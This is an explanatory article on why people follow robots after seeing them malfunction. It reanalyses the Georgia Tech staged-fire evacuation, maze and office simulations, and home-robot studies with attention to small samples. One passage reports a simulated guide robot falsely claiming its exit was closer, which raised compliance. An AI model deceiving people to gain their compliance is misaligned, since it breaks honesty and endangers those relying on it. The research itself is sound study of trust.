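# Why people still follow a robot they have just seen malfunction

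## The staged fire and what it measured

People sometimes keep following a robot's directions after watching it fail. Researchers in human-robot interaction usually call this overtrust. It worries them most when someone's safety depends on the robot, as with a self-driving car or a machine that guides people out of a burning building.

The best-known evidence comes from Georgia Tech. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016) staged a fire in an office building, with artificial smoke and an alarm, and had a robot point people towards an exit. All 26 participants in the main study followed its directions, although half had watched it malfunction a few minutes earlier. Why they did so is still open to argument. They may have thought the malfunction had nothing to do with the fire, or that the robot had information they lacked. The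 smoke and noise may have left them no time to think. The robot's official appearance may have been enough, and the participants knew they were in an experiment that somebody had presumably planned. They may also have felt that the robot was now responsible for getting them out.

A guidance robot is a mobile robot that leads or points people to a destination or an exit. The case for building one is that people evacuate buildings badly without help. They often stay put when an alarm sounds, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), and they sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation, as Wagner (2021) points out in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*.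 Unlike a fixed exit sign, a robot could in principle redirect people as a fire spreads. Paul Robinette, who ran the staged fire for his doctorate, explained in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that his group wanted robots to advise people, whereas traditionally people told robots what to do. That raised the question of whether people would take the advice when bad advice could be dangerous.

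### Compliance, trust and overtrust

The experimenters could see what people did, but the debate since then has mostly been about what those people believed, so behavior and belief need separate terms.

Compliance is doing what the robot directs or asks, whatever one believes about it. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, define trust as the belief that another party, human or robot, will act to reduce a risk that one has taken by relying on that party. They adapted this from older definitions of trust as an attitude or a willingness to be vulnerable. They prefer "belief" because game theory already uses beliefs to estimate how likely another party is to act in a given way.

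A person can comply without trusting. In a trust fall, one player leans backwards and another has to catch her. Suppose a woman at a company training day thinks the colleague behind her is not paying attention, but leans back anyway because her whole department is watching. An observer would see the same fall whether or not she trusted her colleague. Wagner and colleagues note that social pressure can make leaning back feel like the only option.

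The trust fall also serves to explain their formula for risk. In words, the risk of relying on another party is the loss one would suffer if that party failed, multiplied by the probability that it will fail:

R = L × p

Here L is the difference between the outcome if the other party does its part and the outcome if it fails, and p is the probability of failure. Wagner assigns payoffs to the game in the lecture slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. The player gets 12 if she leans back and her partner catches her, 0 if her partner lets her drop, and 6 if she stays upright, whatever her partner does. L is therefore 12. If she puts the chance of a drop at one in four, the risk is 12 × 0.25, or 3.

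The general formula adds up these products over every possible outcome: R(x, y) = Σ L(x, y) p(y), where x is what she counted on, y is what actually happens, and L(x, y) is her loss from the difference. Her partner can fail in only one way, so only one term remains. She then compares R with θ, which represents her aversion to that kind of risk, and stays upright if the risk is too great for her.

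She estimates both L and p, and she can get either wrong. A partner who looks weak raises her estimate of p, and broken glass on the floor raises her estimate of L. A person overtrusts a robot when she relies on it because she underestimates the chance that it will fail, the loss if it does, or both. Nobody can identify overtrust from behaviour alone, because a person may also follow a poor guide when she has judged the risk correctly and sees no better option.

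Wagner and colleagues add a requirement that poses a problem for their own experiment. The person must know she has an alternative whose outcome does not depend on the other party. If it never occurs to her that she could stay upright, leaning back is not evidence of trust.

### The walk, the smoke and the two exits

The researchers staged the fire in a corridor and recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students. According to Wagner's slides, participants received $10, and nobody told those in the main study about the emergency. As far as the volunteers knew, they were going to follow a robot to a room, fill in a survey and do some reading.

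The robot was brightly coloured and labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The volunteer followed it towards the meeting room. An experimenter controlled it from out of sight, which researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz design, so the experimenters could choose when it made mistakes.

In the main study, the robot took 13 of the 26 people directly to the meeting room. With the other 13, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before going on to the meeting room. This detour was the malfunction, meaning a failure by the robot that the person sees before deciding whether to comply. It was fairly mild, since the robot wasted the volunteer's time but still reached the meeting room.

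In the meeting room, the volunteer closed the door, filled in the survey about robots, and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the experimenters filled the corridor outside with artificial, non-toxic smoke, which set off the smoke alarm. According to R&D World, the alarm sounded a buzzer and the words "Evacuate! Smoke! Evacuate!"

When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoky corridor. It was now lit with red LEDs and used white "arms" to point towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer would reach the robot before any exit they knew. The doorway they had come in through was in a different direction and was marked with exit signs.

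Anyone who complied therefore had to go against both the signs and her own memory of the building. Habit should also have favored the exit the signs marked, since evacuees tend to leave by the door they entered, a finding that Wagner's slides credit to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Probably few people misread the robot. Wagner and his collaborators had already tested ways for a robot to give directions in studies with 368 participants, on screen and in person. Participants did not understand directions given by a robot's movement alone, but they easily understood those given with several arms together.

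The obvious weakness of the experiment is that there was no real fire. Ethical rules prevent researchers from putting participants in real danger, and Wagner warns that nobody can assume people in a real emergency will behave as they do in a laboratory. He knew of only one experiment outside his own group that had tested a physical robot on human evacuees, and that robot influenced only about 12% of them to follow it.

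### Who followed the robot

Everyone in the main study followed it: 13 out of 13 after the direct route, and 13 out of 13 after the circuitous one.

Only the 13 people on the circuitous route had seen the robot fail, though, which is a small sample. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just driven in circles, there would be about a one in 18 chance that all 13 followed it. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with widespread refusal, but it cannot exclude a minority who would refuse.

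The 26 also seem to be only the people who left the meeting room. Ubergizmo (2016), a gadget blog, reported that 30 people took part, that the experimenters excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that another two stayed in the room. Leaving those two out of the count is reasonable, since a person who doesn't open the door can't see which way the robot is pointing, but it means that "everyone followed" refers only to people who reached the point of choosing whether to follow the robot.

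With no refusals to study, the experimenters made the robot worse. They ran three further conditions on the remaining 16 volunteers, as exploratory work.

In the broken-robot condition, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room. An experimenter then apologised, told the volunteer that the robot had broken down, and explained how to find the room. Subtracting the other groups from the total of 42 leaves five people in this condition. When they later opened the door, the same robot was directing the evacuation. A volunteer could hardly have taken an announced breakdown for a quirk of route planning, as they might have with a robot that circled twice in the wrong room. Wagner and colleagues report that people still accepted the robot's guidance after such announcements.

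Five others met a robot that stayed immobilised. When the alarm went off, they had to decide whether to take directions from a machine that was visibly still broken.

For the last six participants, the robot gave bad directions during the emergency itself, pointing them to a dark room with no discernible exit and furniture blocking the way. Robinette and colleagues report that most of the six still did not take the safe way out, which was the way they had come in. Some headed for the dark room. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants only began to question the robot's directions when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Groups of five and six are much too small to rank the different failures by how much they discouraged people from following the robot.

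Robinette gave R&D World the totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left through the marked exit. All 26 volunteers in the main study followed the robot. The other 16, in the exploratory conditions, were 11 who followed it, the two who waited and the three who left.

Two years later, Wagner and colleagues published a count that differs from Robinette's by one person. They report that 27 of the 29 people who had seen any kind of failure (13 on the circuitous route and 16 in the exploratory conditions) followed the robot or stood by it, and two walked away. Robinette reported three walking away, which would make it 26 of 29. On either count, about nine in ten stayed with the robot.

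More importantly, "following or standing by" combines two kinds of behaviour. Someone who waits next to a robot for further instructions has not gone where it pointed. By Robinette's figures, 24 of the 29 people (83%) did what the robot directed after seeing it fail. High compliance in a staged evacuation does not seem to have been limited to one group of students. In a later in-person study with 112 subjects, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), about 95% of participants followed the robot.

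### The trust questionnaire

Afterwards the experimenters asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, and 81% indicated that following it meant they trusted it. There are several reasons not to take that answer at face value and infer trust from compliance.

One problem is that people answered the questionnaire after they had followed the robot. A volunteer who had just walked through smoke on its directions could easily infer from having gone where it pointed that she trusted it. Wagner and colleagues also think people inferred their answers from what they had done. If they are right, the questionnaire is a second record of compliance and adds little evidence about what people believed.

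There was also hardly anyone to compare the followers with. Nobody in the main study refused to follow the robot, so researchers could not check whether people who reported trusting it were more likely to follow it.

Other experiments by the same group suggest that people's reports of trust can differ from what they do. In one, participants could earn a bonus by getting out of an on-screen maze quickly. After a robot had guided them badly, they tended to report less trust in it, yet many kept using it on the grounds that a bad guide was better than none. In another, 128 people read short stories and judged whether a character's choice indicated trust. Their answers agreed with the researchers' 93% of the time when a story met the researchers' conditions for trust, but only 66% of the time when it was written to break them. Wagner and colleagues suspect that readers who could not relate a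 story to ordinary life invented reasons for their answers. A student explaining their behavior in the staged fire may well have done the same.

Trust also requires that the person know she has an alternative. Few participants noticed the exit sign, according to Wagner's slides. A volunteer who saw only one way to go did not choose the robot over an alternative, whatever she wrote afterwards. Others told the experimenters that they had thought the danger was part of the experiment. That belief brings L in the formula close to zero, and trust requires a risk. Wagner and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether trust played any part in the decision.

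Asking participants before the alarm how likely the robot was to lead people astray would have come closer to measuring p. But it would also have reminded them of the robot's mistake just before they had to decide.

### The prediction that failed

The experimenters had expected the malfunction to stop people from following. Under their formula, someone who has just watched a robot lose its way should raise her estimate of p. In a fire L is large, so R is high, and a person with a marked exit in the other direction should use it. Their earlier simulated evacuations, in which participants moved through a building on a screen, had suggested the same thing. If anything, the team worried that people would trust the robot too little. Robinette told reporters, as quoted by Ubergizmo, that they had thought they would "have to do something to prove the robot was trustworthy."

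The prediction assumes that the person in the doorway regards the circling as a failure and expects the robot to fail again during the evacuation. It also assumes that she believes the fire could hurt her and knows there is another way out. Finally, it assumes that she weighs all of this before she moves and finds the risk too high. All 13 people who had watched the robot go round in circles followed it, so at least one of these assumptions must have been false for each of them. Wagner and colleagues list the result among the evidence that conflicts with their framework, and they offer several possible reasons for it without settling on one.

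## Whether a malfunction really leaves compliance unchanged

In the staged fire, all 13 people who had seen the robot malfunction followed it, and so did all 13 who had not. But groups this small can give equal counts even when there is a real difference, and when the same team ran similar evacuations on a screen, far fewer people followed the robot after it had failed. We should therefore check how large an effect the staged fire could have missed before trying to explain why the malfunction had no effect.

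### What 13 out of 13 can rule out

Suppose a fraction r of people would refuse to follow a robot after watching it drive in circles. The chance that a sample of 13 contains no refusals is then (1 − r)^13. If r is 10%, that chance is about 25%.

Statisticians usually summarise this with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values of r that fit the observed result reasonably well. Its upper end is the value of r at which (1 − r)^13 falls to 0.025, so the interval for the refusal rate after the malfunction runs from 0 to about 25%. The interval is the same for the 13 people who took the direct route, because none of them refused either.

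Fisher's exact test can compare the two groups. It gives the probability, p, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the malfunction had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat p below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. With nobody refusing after the direct route, five of the 13 people on the circuitous route would have had to refuse for the difference to be significant (p = 0.039). Four refusals, nearly a third of the group, would have given p = 0.096, which is not significant.

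The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If the malfunction made 30% of people refuse, and nobody refused otherwise, five or more refusals would occur only about a third of the time. If it made half of them refuse, that would happen about 87% of the time.

There was also a ceiling effect, meaning that a difference was hard to detect because nearly everyone in every group gave the same response. If 1% of people would refuse to follow a robot that had behaved well and 10% would refuse after a malfunction, refusal would be ten times as likely after a malfunction. But the experimenters could still expect only about one refusal among the 13 people who saw the malfunction, and 22% of such experiments would have no refusals in either group. A volunteer who thought worse of the robot and hesitated before following it also counts the same as one who never doubted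 it. Timing how long each person paused before setting off might have revealed a difference that the count missed.

All 26 people in the main study followed the robot, but five of the 16 in the exploratory conditions waited beside it or left by the marked exit, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). The comparison is loose because some of those 16 people faced a robot that was still broken, or plainly wrong, during the emergency. Still, the difference counts against the idea that these volunteers would have followed the robot whatever it did.

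### A faulty robot in the home

A team at the University of Hertfordshire had already seen people do what a faulty robot asked, in a setting with no emergency. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants interact with a home companion robot in either a correct or a faulty mode, and the robot then made some unusual requests. Forty people took part, according to the university's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, in a house that the university keeps for robot research.

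In *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a student replication by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, the robot first did its tasks flawlessly in the correct mode or responded wrongly to people's requests in the faulty mode. It then made odd requests of its own, asking people to pour orange juice into a plant pot, throw away a pile of unopened letters, and log in to a laptop with a password. It also asked them to look at and disclose confidential information on the laptop.

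Participants who had seen the robot make mistakes rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy. But Salem and colleagues concluded that its performance did not seem to substantially influence whether people complied. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) reports that more than half of the participants did as the robot asked, even with requests like the orange juice one.

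Compliance did depend on the request itself, particularly on whether its effects could be undone. Someone can take letters back out of a bin, for instance, but cannot get orange juice out of soil. This makes the Hertfordshire result more informative than the corridor result in one respect, because compliance was not stuck at 100% and the experiment could detect something that changed it. The university's own summary, that the vast majority of people "will blindly follow a robot's requests", also looks too strong, since people who weigh whether they can undo an action are not following blindly.

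Still, an effect of the robot's errors would have been harder to detect than an effect of the request. Each participant received several requests, so the researchers could compare one person's responses across requests, but each participant saw the robot in only one mode. If the 40 people were split evenly, there were 20 in each mode. If 14 of the 20 with the correct robot had poured the juice, the difference would have been statistically significant only if six or fewer of the 20 with the faulty robot had done so, a drop from 70% to 30%. Salem and colleagues' conclusion that faulty behavior "does not seem to substantially influence" compliance is about as strong a claim as a study of 40 people can support. Kannan and colleagues also saw roughly equal compliance with a correct and a faulty robot, but their study had too few students to add much evidence.

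### Lower ratings after an error

Other laboratory experiments have looked for the drop in trust that the Hertfordshire team found, with mixed results. *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, by Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, describes two studies with 160 participants in total. In one, 100 people built a toy car out of plastic nuts and bolts while a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, gave them instructions. For some participants, the robot knocked parts off the table. For others, it gave a wrong instruction at the first step, which made the last step impossible until the robot or the experimenter corrected it. The remaining 34 people had a robot that made no mistakes.

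Participants then rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 10 and answered four questions about working with it again, each about one setting: in a factory, in an office, at home, or as a carer for a relative. Those who had seen an error gave lower trust ratings (p = 0.03). A randomly chosen participant who had the faultless robot was about 63% likely to have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen participant who had seen an error, where 50% would mean no difference. The other four questions showed no significant effect. The trust result is weak evidence because, if the five questions were independent, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

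The other study used distance as a measure of trust. Sixty adults, nearly all of them Dutch, met a humanoid robot called Pepper. It either made no mistake, knocked over a pile of items, or got the experimenter's gender wrong after the experimenter had said the robot could recognise gender. People who had watched it knock things over walked closer to it afterwards than people who had seen no error (p = 0.015). But when the robot approached them, they told it to stop earlier. Perhaps they were curious about a clumsy robot as long as they controlled the distance. Flook and colleagues call the closer approach counterintuitive and describe the overall effect of errors across both studies as weak.

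Sarkar and colleagues found that faults had no significant effect on how trustworthy people considered Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that helped them assemble a toy car. The study had only 18 participants, though, and the faults can't have been very obvious. Five of the ten people whose robot worked correctly believed it had made a mistake, and one person whose robot gave wrong instructions noticed nothing wrong.

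Neither Flook nor Sarkar measured compliance, so their results apply only to the ratings. An error also had little consequence for these participants. Flook and colleagues point out that a wrong instruction would at most annoy someone building a children's toy with no time limit, who might enjoy meeting a robot enough not to mind.

### One failure in a maze

Compliance did fall in the Georgia Tech team's own simulations, where a failure had consequences for the participant. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. Each participant had to escape an office-like maze, seen in first person and navigated with the arrow keys. Before starting, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. They chose again before a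 second, different maze, once they knew how the robot had performed.

An efficient robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds. A circuitous robot explored many wrong routes and took about 90 seconds. An incorrect robot led the participant to a corner with no exit in sight and stopped. The researchers had tried other failures in pilot studies and dropped them, mostly because participants took too long to realise anything was wrong. When the robot searched the whole maze except where the exit was, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

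In one version of the experiment, the risk was financial. Participants could earn a $1 bonus by getting out of the maze within 30 seconds, after which the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. Of 106 participants, 90 accepted the robot's help in the first maze, 30 with each type of robot. Of the 60 people whose robot failed, 42 (70%) chose the robot again.

That is a drop of 30%, but the failure does not account for all of it. Five of the 30 people with an efficient robot also chose not to use it in the second maze, mostly because they wanted to try to find the exit themselves. The fair comparison is between the 83% who kept using an efficient robot and the 70% who kept using one that had failed, a gap of 13 percentage points that is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). As in the corridor, the failure may still have had an effect, since the counts are compatible with anything from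 a slight increase in use to a fall of about 31 points.

Reported trust differed much more. Before the second maze, 80% of the people with an efficient robot trusted it, compared with 40% of those whose robot had failed. Wagner and colleagues wrote that people used a robot they distrusted because a bad guide was better than none, but curiosity was a more common reason in the comments listed in the original paper. Of the 20 people who chose a failed robot again without reporting trust in it, 12 said they were curious and two said the robot did better than they would alone.

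Participants were told in the instructions that people with a slow robot typically earned nothing and people without a robot typically earned about 50 cents, so they had a financial reason to prefer no guide to a bad one. But only about half named money as their main motive, and the rest named saving time or having fun. Robinette and colleagues came to doubt that a small bonus could substitute for danger at all.

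They therefore ran the experiment again as an emergency, with 129 new participants. The instructions asked people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them that they would survive only if they found the exit within 60 seconds. A countdown and a message to leave the building stayed on the screen throughout. Only about 70% accepted the robot at the start, compared with 85% in the bonus version, and many said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine.

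After a good first run, 29 of 30 people chose the robot again. Robinette and colleagues report that half of the participants stopped using the robot after it failed, although the paper's breakdown of individual choices gives 29 of 60, or 48%. The type of failure made little difference, since 15 of 30 people went back to the circuitous robot and 16 of 30 to the incorrect one. All 60 had initially accepted the robot, so the result leaves out people who were wary of it from the start.

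The survival story seems to have made people more careful than the bonus did, but the researchers changed other things at the same time. They gave the robot waving arms and signs identifying it as an emergency robot, set a different time limit, and described a building instead of a maze in the instructions. Robinette and colleagues believe that participants took the emergency seriously, and one participant wrote "Burning building, needed to get out". But not everyone behaved as if their life depended on the choice. Of the 31 people who went back to a robot that had failed them, 13 said they were curious.

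### The simulated office

The corridor experiment was meant to repeat a different simulation with a real robot. In that simulation, described in Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, participants followed a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. The robot either went there directly or first led them through and around another room. Participants then answered whether it had done a good job. Next, they read on the screen that a fire alarm had gone off and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly.

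Participants had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible standard exit sign pointed to another exit about the same distance away. Participants could also go back to the main entrance. The instructions told them that they could take any path and that their payment did not depend on their choice.

Of the 56 people who had taken the direct route, 71% followed the robot, compared with 24% of the 58 who had taken the circuitous route. The malfunction was about as mild as the one in the corridor, since the robot wandered but still arrived, yet participants judged the robot worse for it. All but one of the people on the direct route said it had done a good job guiding them, while only 21 of the 58 on the circuitous route said so.

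Robinette and colleagues also tested whether the robot could regain people's trust. In further groups, it took the circuitous route and then displayed a message in a speech bubble. For some participants, it apologised or promised to be a better guide next time as soon as it reached the meeting room. For others, it apologised during the emergency or promised then to be a better guide "this time". In one more group, it claimed during the emergency that its exit was closer, which was not really true, and participants did not check.

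Each message during the emergency raised compliance significantly above the level for the circuitous route with no message, to about the level for an efficient robot. An apology or promise in the meeting room did not raise it significantly, even though the emergency followed very soon after. An empty speech bubble during the emergency didn't either, so attracting attention probably wasn't enough. The researchers suggest that people can easily discount a promise about next time, because there may never be a next time, whereas a promise about this time concerns a choice they are making right now.

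The evidence on timing is stronger for the promise than for the apology. In direct comparisons, the early and late promises differed significantly (p = 0.003), but the early and late apologies did not (p = 0.089). The experiment therefore did not establish that a late apology works better than an early one, though it may well. Several of the p-values also do not match the test statistics printed beside them, which is a reason for caution about borderline results, but the gap between 71% and 24% is far too large to be affected.

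The study's exclusions could also have made the messages look more effective than they were. The researchers left out anyone who could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards, which removed 29% of 450 people. Judging by the sample sizes in the paper, nearly all of them came from the groups with a speech bubble, which ended up with between 25 and 41 people each, while the two groups without one kept 56 and 58. People who missed the message may have been paying less attention to the robot and so may have been less likely to follow it. Leaving them out would then raise the compliance rate only in the groups with a message. The comparison of the early promise with the late one is less vulnerable to this bias, since the researchers applied the same filter to both groups, but those groups had only 25 and 33 people.

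Robinette and colleagues planned to test these repairs next with a real robot in a real building. But in the corridor, everyone followed the robot even after it took a circuitous route, so an apology had no lost compliance to restore.

### From the screen to the corridor

The counts for all four evacuations look like this.

| Experiment | Followed after good guidance | Followed after a malfunction |
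|---|---|---|
| Staged fire in the corridor | 13 of 13 (100%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| Maze with a money bonus | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Maze as an emergency | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Simulated office | 40 of 56 (71%) | 14 of 58 (24%) |

All 13 people in the corridor followed the robot after it malfunctioned. That is too small a sample to show that the malfunction had no effect, but it does show that any drop in compliance was much smaller than in the simulated office. If only 24% of the corridor volunteers had been willing to follow the robot after the malfunction, the chance of all 13 doing so would have been about one in 100 million. At 52%, the rate in the emergency maze, it would have been about one in 5,000.

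People in the corridor were also more likely to follow a robot that had done nothing wrong. All 13 of them followed it, while in the simulated office 16 of the 56 people on the direct route ignored it. If the corridor volunteers had been as likely to ignore the robot as the people in the office, all 13 would have followed it only about once in 80 experiments. Something about the corridor situation seems to have made almost everyone follow the robot, whether or not it had failed, so explaining why people overlooked a mistake is not enough to explain the result.

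The malfunction probably doesn't explain the difference, because the robot in the simulated office malfunctioned in much the same way, by taking a detour on the way to a meeting room. But the situations differed in at least five other ways.

One possible reason people followed the robot is that it was physically there. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over a video link. If presence has the same effect in an evacuation, a robot on a screen would be easier to ignore than one in the room.

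The smoke was another difference. Participants in the corridor could see and smell it and could hear the alarm, while those in the simulated office read about the alarm on the screen. The simulations did put people under time pressure, arguably more explicitly than the corridor did, with a clock that counted down in tenths of a second. That pressure was evidently not enough to make people follow a robot that had just guided them badly.

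The simulations also made it obvious that participants had a choice. In the mazes, they had to say whether they wanted the robot before they could start, and in the office the instructions stated that any path was acceptable. Nobody asked the volunteers in the corridor whether they wanted the robot, which was already pointing when they opened a door.

The alternatives were also easier to see on the screen than in the corridor, where few people noticed the exit sign. Of the 149 people across all the simulated office groups who did not follow the robot, 126 went to the nearby marked exit and only 11 went back the way they had come.

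Finally, the participants differed. The simulations used online workers with an average age of about 32, who earned about $2 and took part without an experimenter in the room. The corridor volunteers were mostly college students who had met the researchers in person. Either group could be more or less willing than most people to follow instructions.

All of these changed at once between the screen and the corridor, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. Researchers would have to vary them one at a time, for instance by pointing out the marked exit to half of the volunteers before the smoke appears. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, a talk given eight years after the staged fire, Wagner (2024) still maintained that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations. How much a malfunction reduces that tendency in person is a separate question, which would take a much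 larger experiment to answer. If 95% of people follow a robot that has behaved well, roughly the rate in the 2023 in-person study, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 50 people per group, nearly four times as many as in the staged fire.

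## Whether people thought the malfunction mattered for the emergency

The first explanation that Wagner and colleagues suggest is that volunteers who had watched the robot drive in circles may have thought the detour had nothing to do with the fire. In this explanation, they noticed that something had gone wrong, but judged that trouble finding a meeting room was poor evidence of how well the robot could guide people out of a fire. Their opinion of it as an emergency guide therefore stayed the same.

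If all of that is true, it explains why the detour made no visible difference, but not why she followed the robot at all. She must also have thought highly enough of the robot beforehand to prefer its exit to the door she had come in by.

### Three ways to discount a failure

People may discount a robot's failure because they think it is irrelevant to the new task. They may also not notice the failure, or they may forgive it while accepting that the robot could fail again, as they might forgive a colleague who took a wrong turn.

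Experimenters need to know more than whether people followed the robot to tell these explanations apart. If people overlook the failure, their opinion of the robot should not fall, and pointing the failure out should make them more reluctant to follow it. If they think the failure is irrelevant, they should rate the robot lower at the task it failed but not at the new one, and they should stop following it once it fails at something similar to the new task. If they forgive the failure, they may trust the robot less and should admit that it may well fail again, but they should still follow it, at least until it fails repeatedly.

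### What people noticed

According to Wagner and colleagues, most participants in the corridor experiment said they recognised the robot's early mistake, and they still chose to follow it. A few of the 13 may have seen nothing wrong, but that cannot explain why the others followed the robot.

This poses little difficulty for the idea that people thought the detour uninformative about the evacuation, though Wagner and colleagues also present it as one. A volunteer's answer shows only that she noticed the robot get lost on the way to a meeting. She can be certain that it did and equally certain that this has no bearing on a fire.

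People seldom miss a robot's errors outside the laboratory either. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed the people who ordered from it, with no experimenter present. The 49 participants saw 43 errors between them, such as the robot failing to pick up a coffee capsule or press the brew button. All but one of the errors drew a visible reaction.

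Smiling is weak evidence that people noticed an error. They smiled during 60% of the errors, but in 62% of visits they also smiled at some point when nothing was going wrong. They grimaced at 21% of the errors and physically helped the robot during 44%. These reactions are stronger evidence, because the researchers saw neither of them outside the errors.

People responded to the errors in quite different ways. The robot made more than one error in 13 visits. People helped it in nine of these visits and disengaged in six, by looking at their phones, reading the consent forms or walking away (some visits included both). A few people began to predict the next mistake. Seven participants came back for another visit, and three of them reacted visibly when the robot managed a step it had got wrong before. One remarked, "oh it worked this time". These people had remembered the failure and half expected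 it again, but had still come back for coffee.

That suggests people were forgiving the errors rather than failing to notice them, but mistakes in making coffee are easy to forgive, since the worst likely outcome was a cup of hot water and the robot could try again. People put off by the errors may also never have returned, in which case the researchers could not have filmed their second visit.

### A meeting room and a fire exit

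Volunteers had some reason to think the detour was irrelevant to the emergency. On the way to the meeting, the robot had to travel through the building and pick out one room among several. During the fire it stood still and pointed, so it could not take a wrong turn. A volunteer might have assumed that someone had programmed the exit's position into it, much as someone decides where to hang an exit sign. By then the robot also had its red lights on and its arms raised, as though it had switched to a separate emergency mode.

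On the other hand, both jobs involve navigation in the same building. To point correctly, a robot has to track its position and the direction it is facing. This one had gone into the wrong room and circled there twice, so it had apparently lost track of both.

People in the simulated office seem to have agreed with the second argument. The change of job was the same, but the detour there cut compliance from 71% to 24%. People evidently don't always dismiss a detour on the way to a meeting when an alarm goes off.

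The simulation may have encouraged participants to take the malfunction into account. They had to say whether the robot had done a good job of guiding them, and the emergency came straight afterwards, so anyone who had just answered "no" had a reason fresh in mind not to follow it. The corridor volunteers spent part of the interval reading a magazine article. If that difference mattered, they may not have been thinking about the detour when they opened the door, rather than having judged it irrelevant.

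Most of the six people whose robot pointed them to a dark room during the fire still did not take the safe way out. A belief that the malfunction was irrelevant to the emergency cannot explain this either, because the robot made that mistake while doing its emergency job.

### Errors with worse consequences

The corridor robot's mistake only delayed people slightly. Perhaps they would have taken a more serious mistake into account in the emergency. In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues varied how serious a robot's errors were and when it made them, then presented people with a fire.

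Of the 200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 154 passed attention checks, and only their answers were analysed. Each participant worked through an illustrated story about living with a household robot called Jace, which carried out ten tasks. In one group, Jace did every task correctly. In the other four, it made errors in the first three and last three tasks and did the middle four correctly. Depending on the group, the errors were all severe, all trivial, severe at first and trivial later, or trivial at first and severe later.

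The researchers chose the errors from an earlier study in which other people rated how bad the consequences were. In the severe errors, Jace put the user's phone in a toaster to charge it, left the pet hamster outside in very cold weather, told a visitor the user's secrets, or brought a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol. In the trivial errors, it picked up the wrong jigsaw piece or left a drink out of reach.

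At the end of Rossi and colleagues' study, a fire broke out in the kitchen. Participants could leave it to the robot, Jace, deal with it themselves, tackle it with Jace, or get out with Jace and call the fire brigade. Their choices depended on what they had seen the robot do (p = 0.001). People who had seen no errors left the fire to Jace more often than chance would explain and were less likely to deal with it themselves. People who had seen severe errors at the start and end of the interaction tended to deal with the fire themselves and avoided tackling it with Jace. Those who had seen small errors tended to tackle it with Jace.

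So a robot's conduct in ordinary chores does affect what people would do with it in a fire. Their explanations support this, since those who did not trust Jace mostly cited its errors. One wrote that it "could not do the important things correctly", and a few accused it of starting the fire. Others forgave it because it had recovered after its early mistakes.

However, the severe errors were arguably more relevant to the emergency than a detour is. An owner who has seen a robot put a phone in a toaster has a fairly direct reason not to leave the robot alone with a fire. The participants were also in no danger when they made their choice, and the written list they chose from included two options that did not rely on the robot to fight the fire.

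The evidence on timing is weaker. Rossi and colleagues conclude that errors damage trust more when they come at the beginning and have severe consequences. Separating timing from severity would require comparing the group that saw severe errors first with the group that saw them last. But all the individual results they list as significant come from the group with no errors and the group with severe errors at both ends.

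In a live version of the study, six people each visited a real robot six times over three weeks in the University of Hertfordshire's research house. Three of them saw the robot make serious errors on the first day, and the other three on the last. For example, the robot repeated a participant's personal information to a visitor, and an experimenter rushed in to say, falsely, that it had left the gas on. When an alarm then signalled a fire in the garage, all three people who had seen the errors on the last day wanted the robot to handle the fire, either alone or with them, but none of the three who had seen them on the first day did. With only six people, even a complete split like this is not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

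If early errors are worse, the corridor result is harder to explain, because the detour was almost the first thing the volunteers saw the robot do. They may have discounted it partly because it was mild, but that cannot be the full explanation, since most people in the simulated office did not follow the robot after an equally mild detour.

### An attentive robot that gets things wrong

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* tests more directly whether people carry a failure over from one job to another, because the two jobs had very little in common. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for ten cubes. Some cubes had symbols that the student needed in order to decode a message. For half of the students, the dog found useful cubes. For the other half, it found nothing or led them to useless ones, with a single exception.

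The researchers also varied how attentive the dog was. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when she found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when she found a useless one. The inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react to what she found. A hidden operator controlled the dog in every group.

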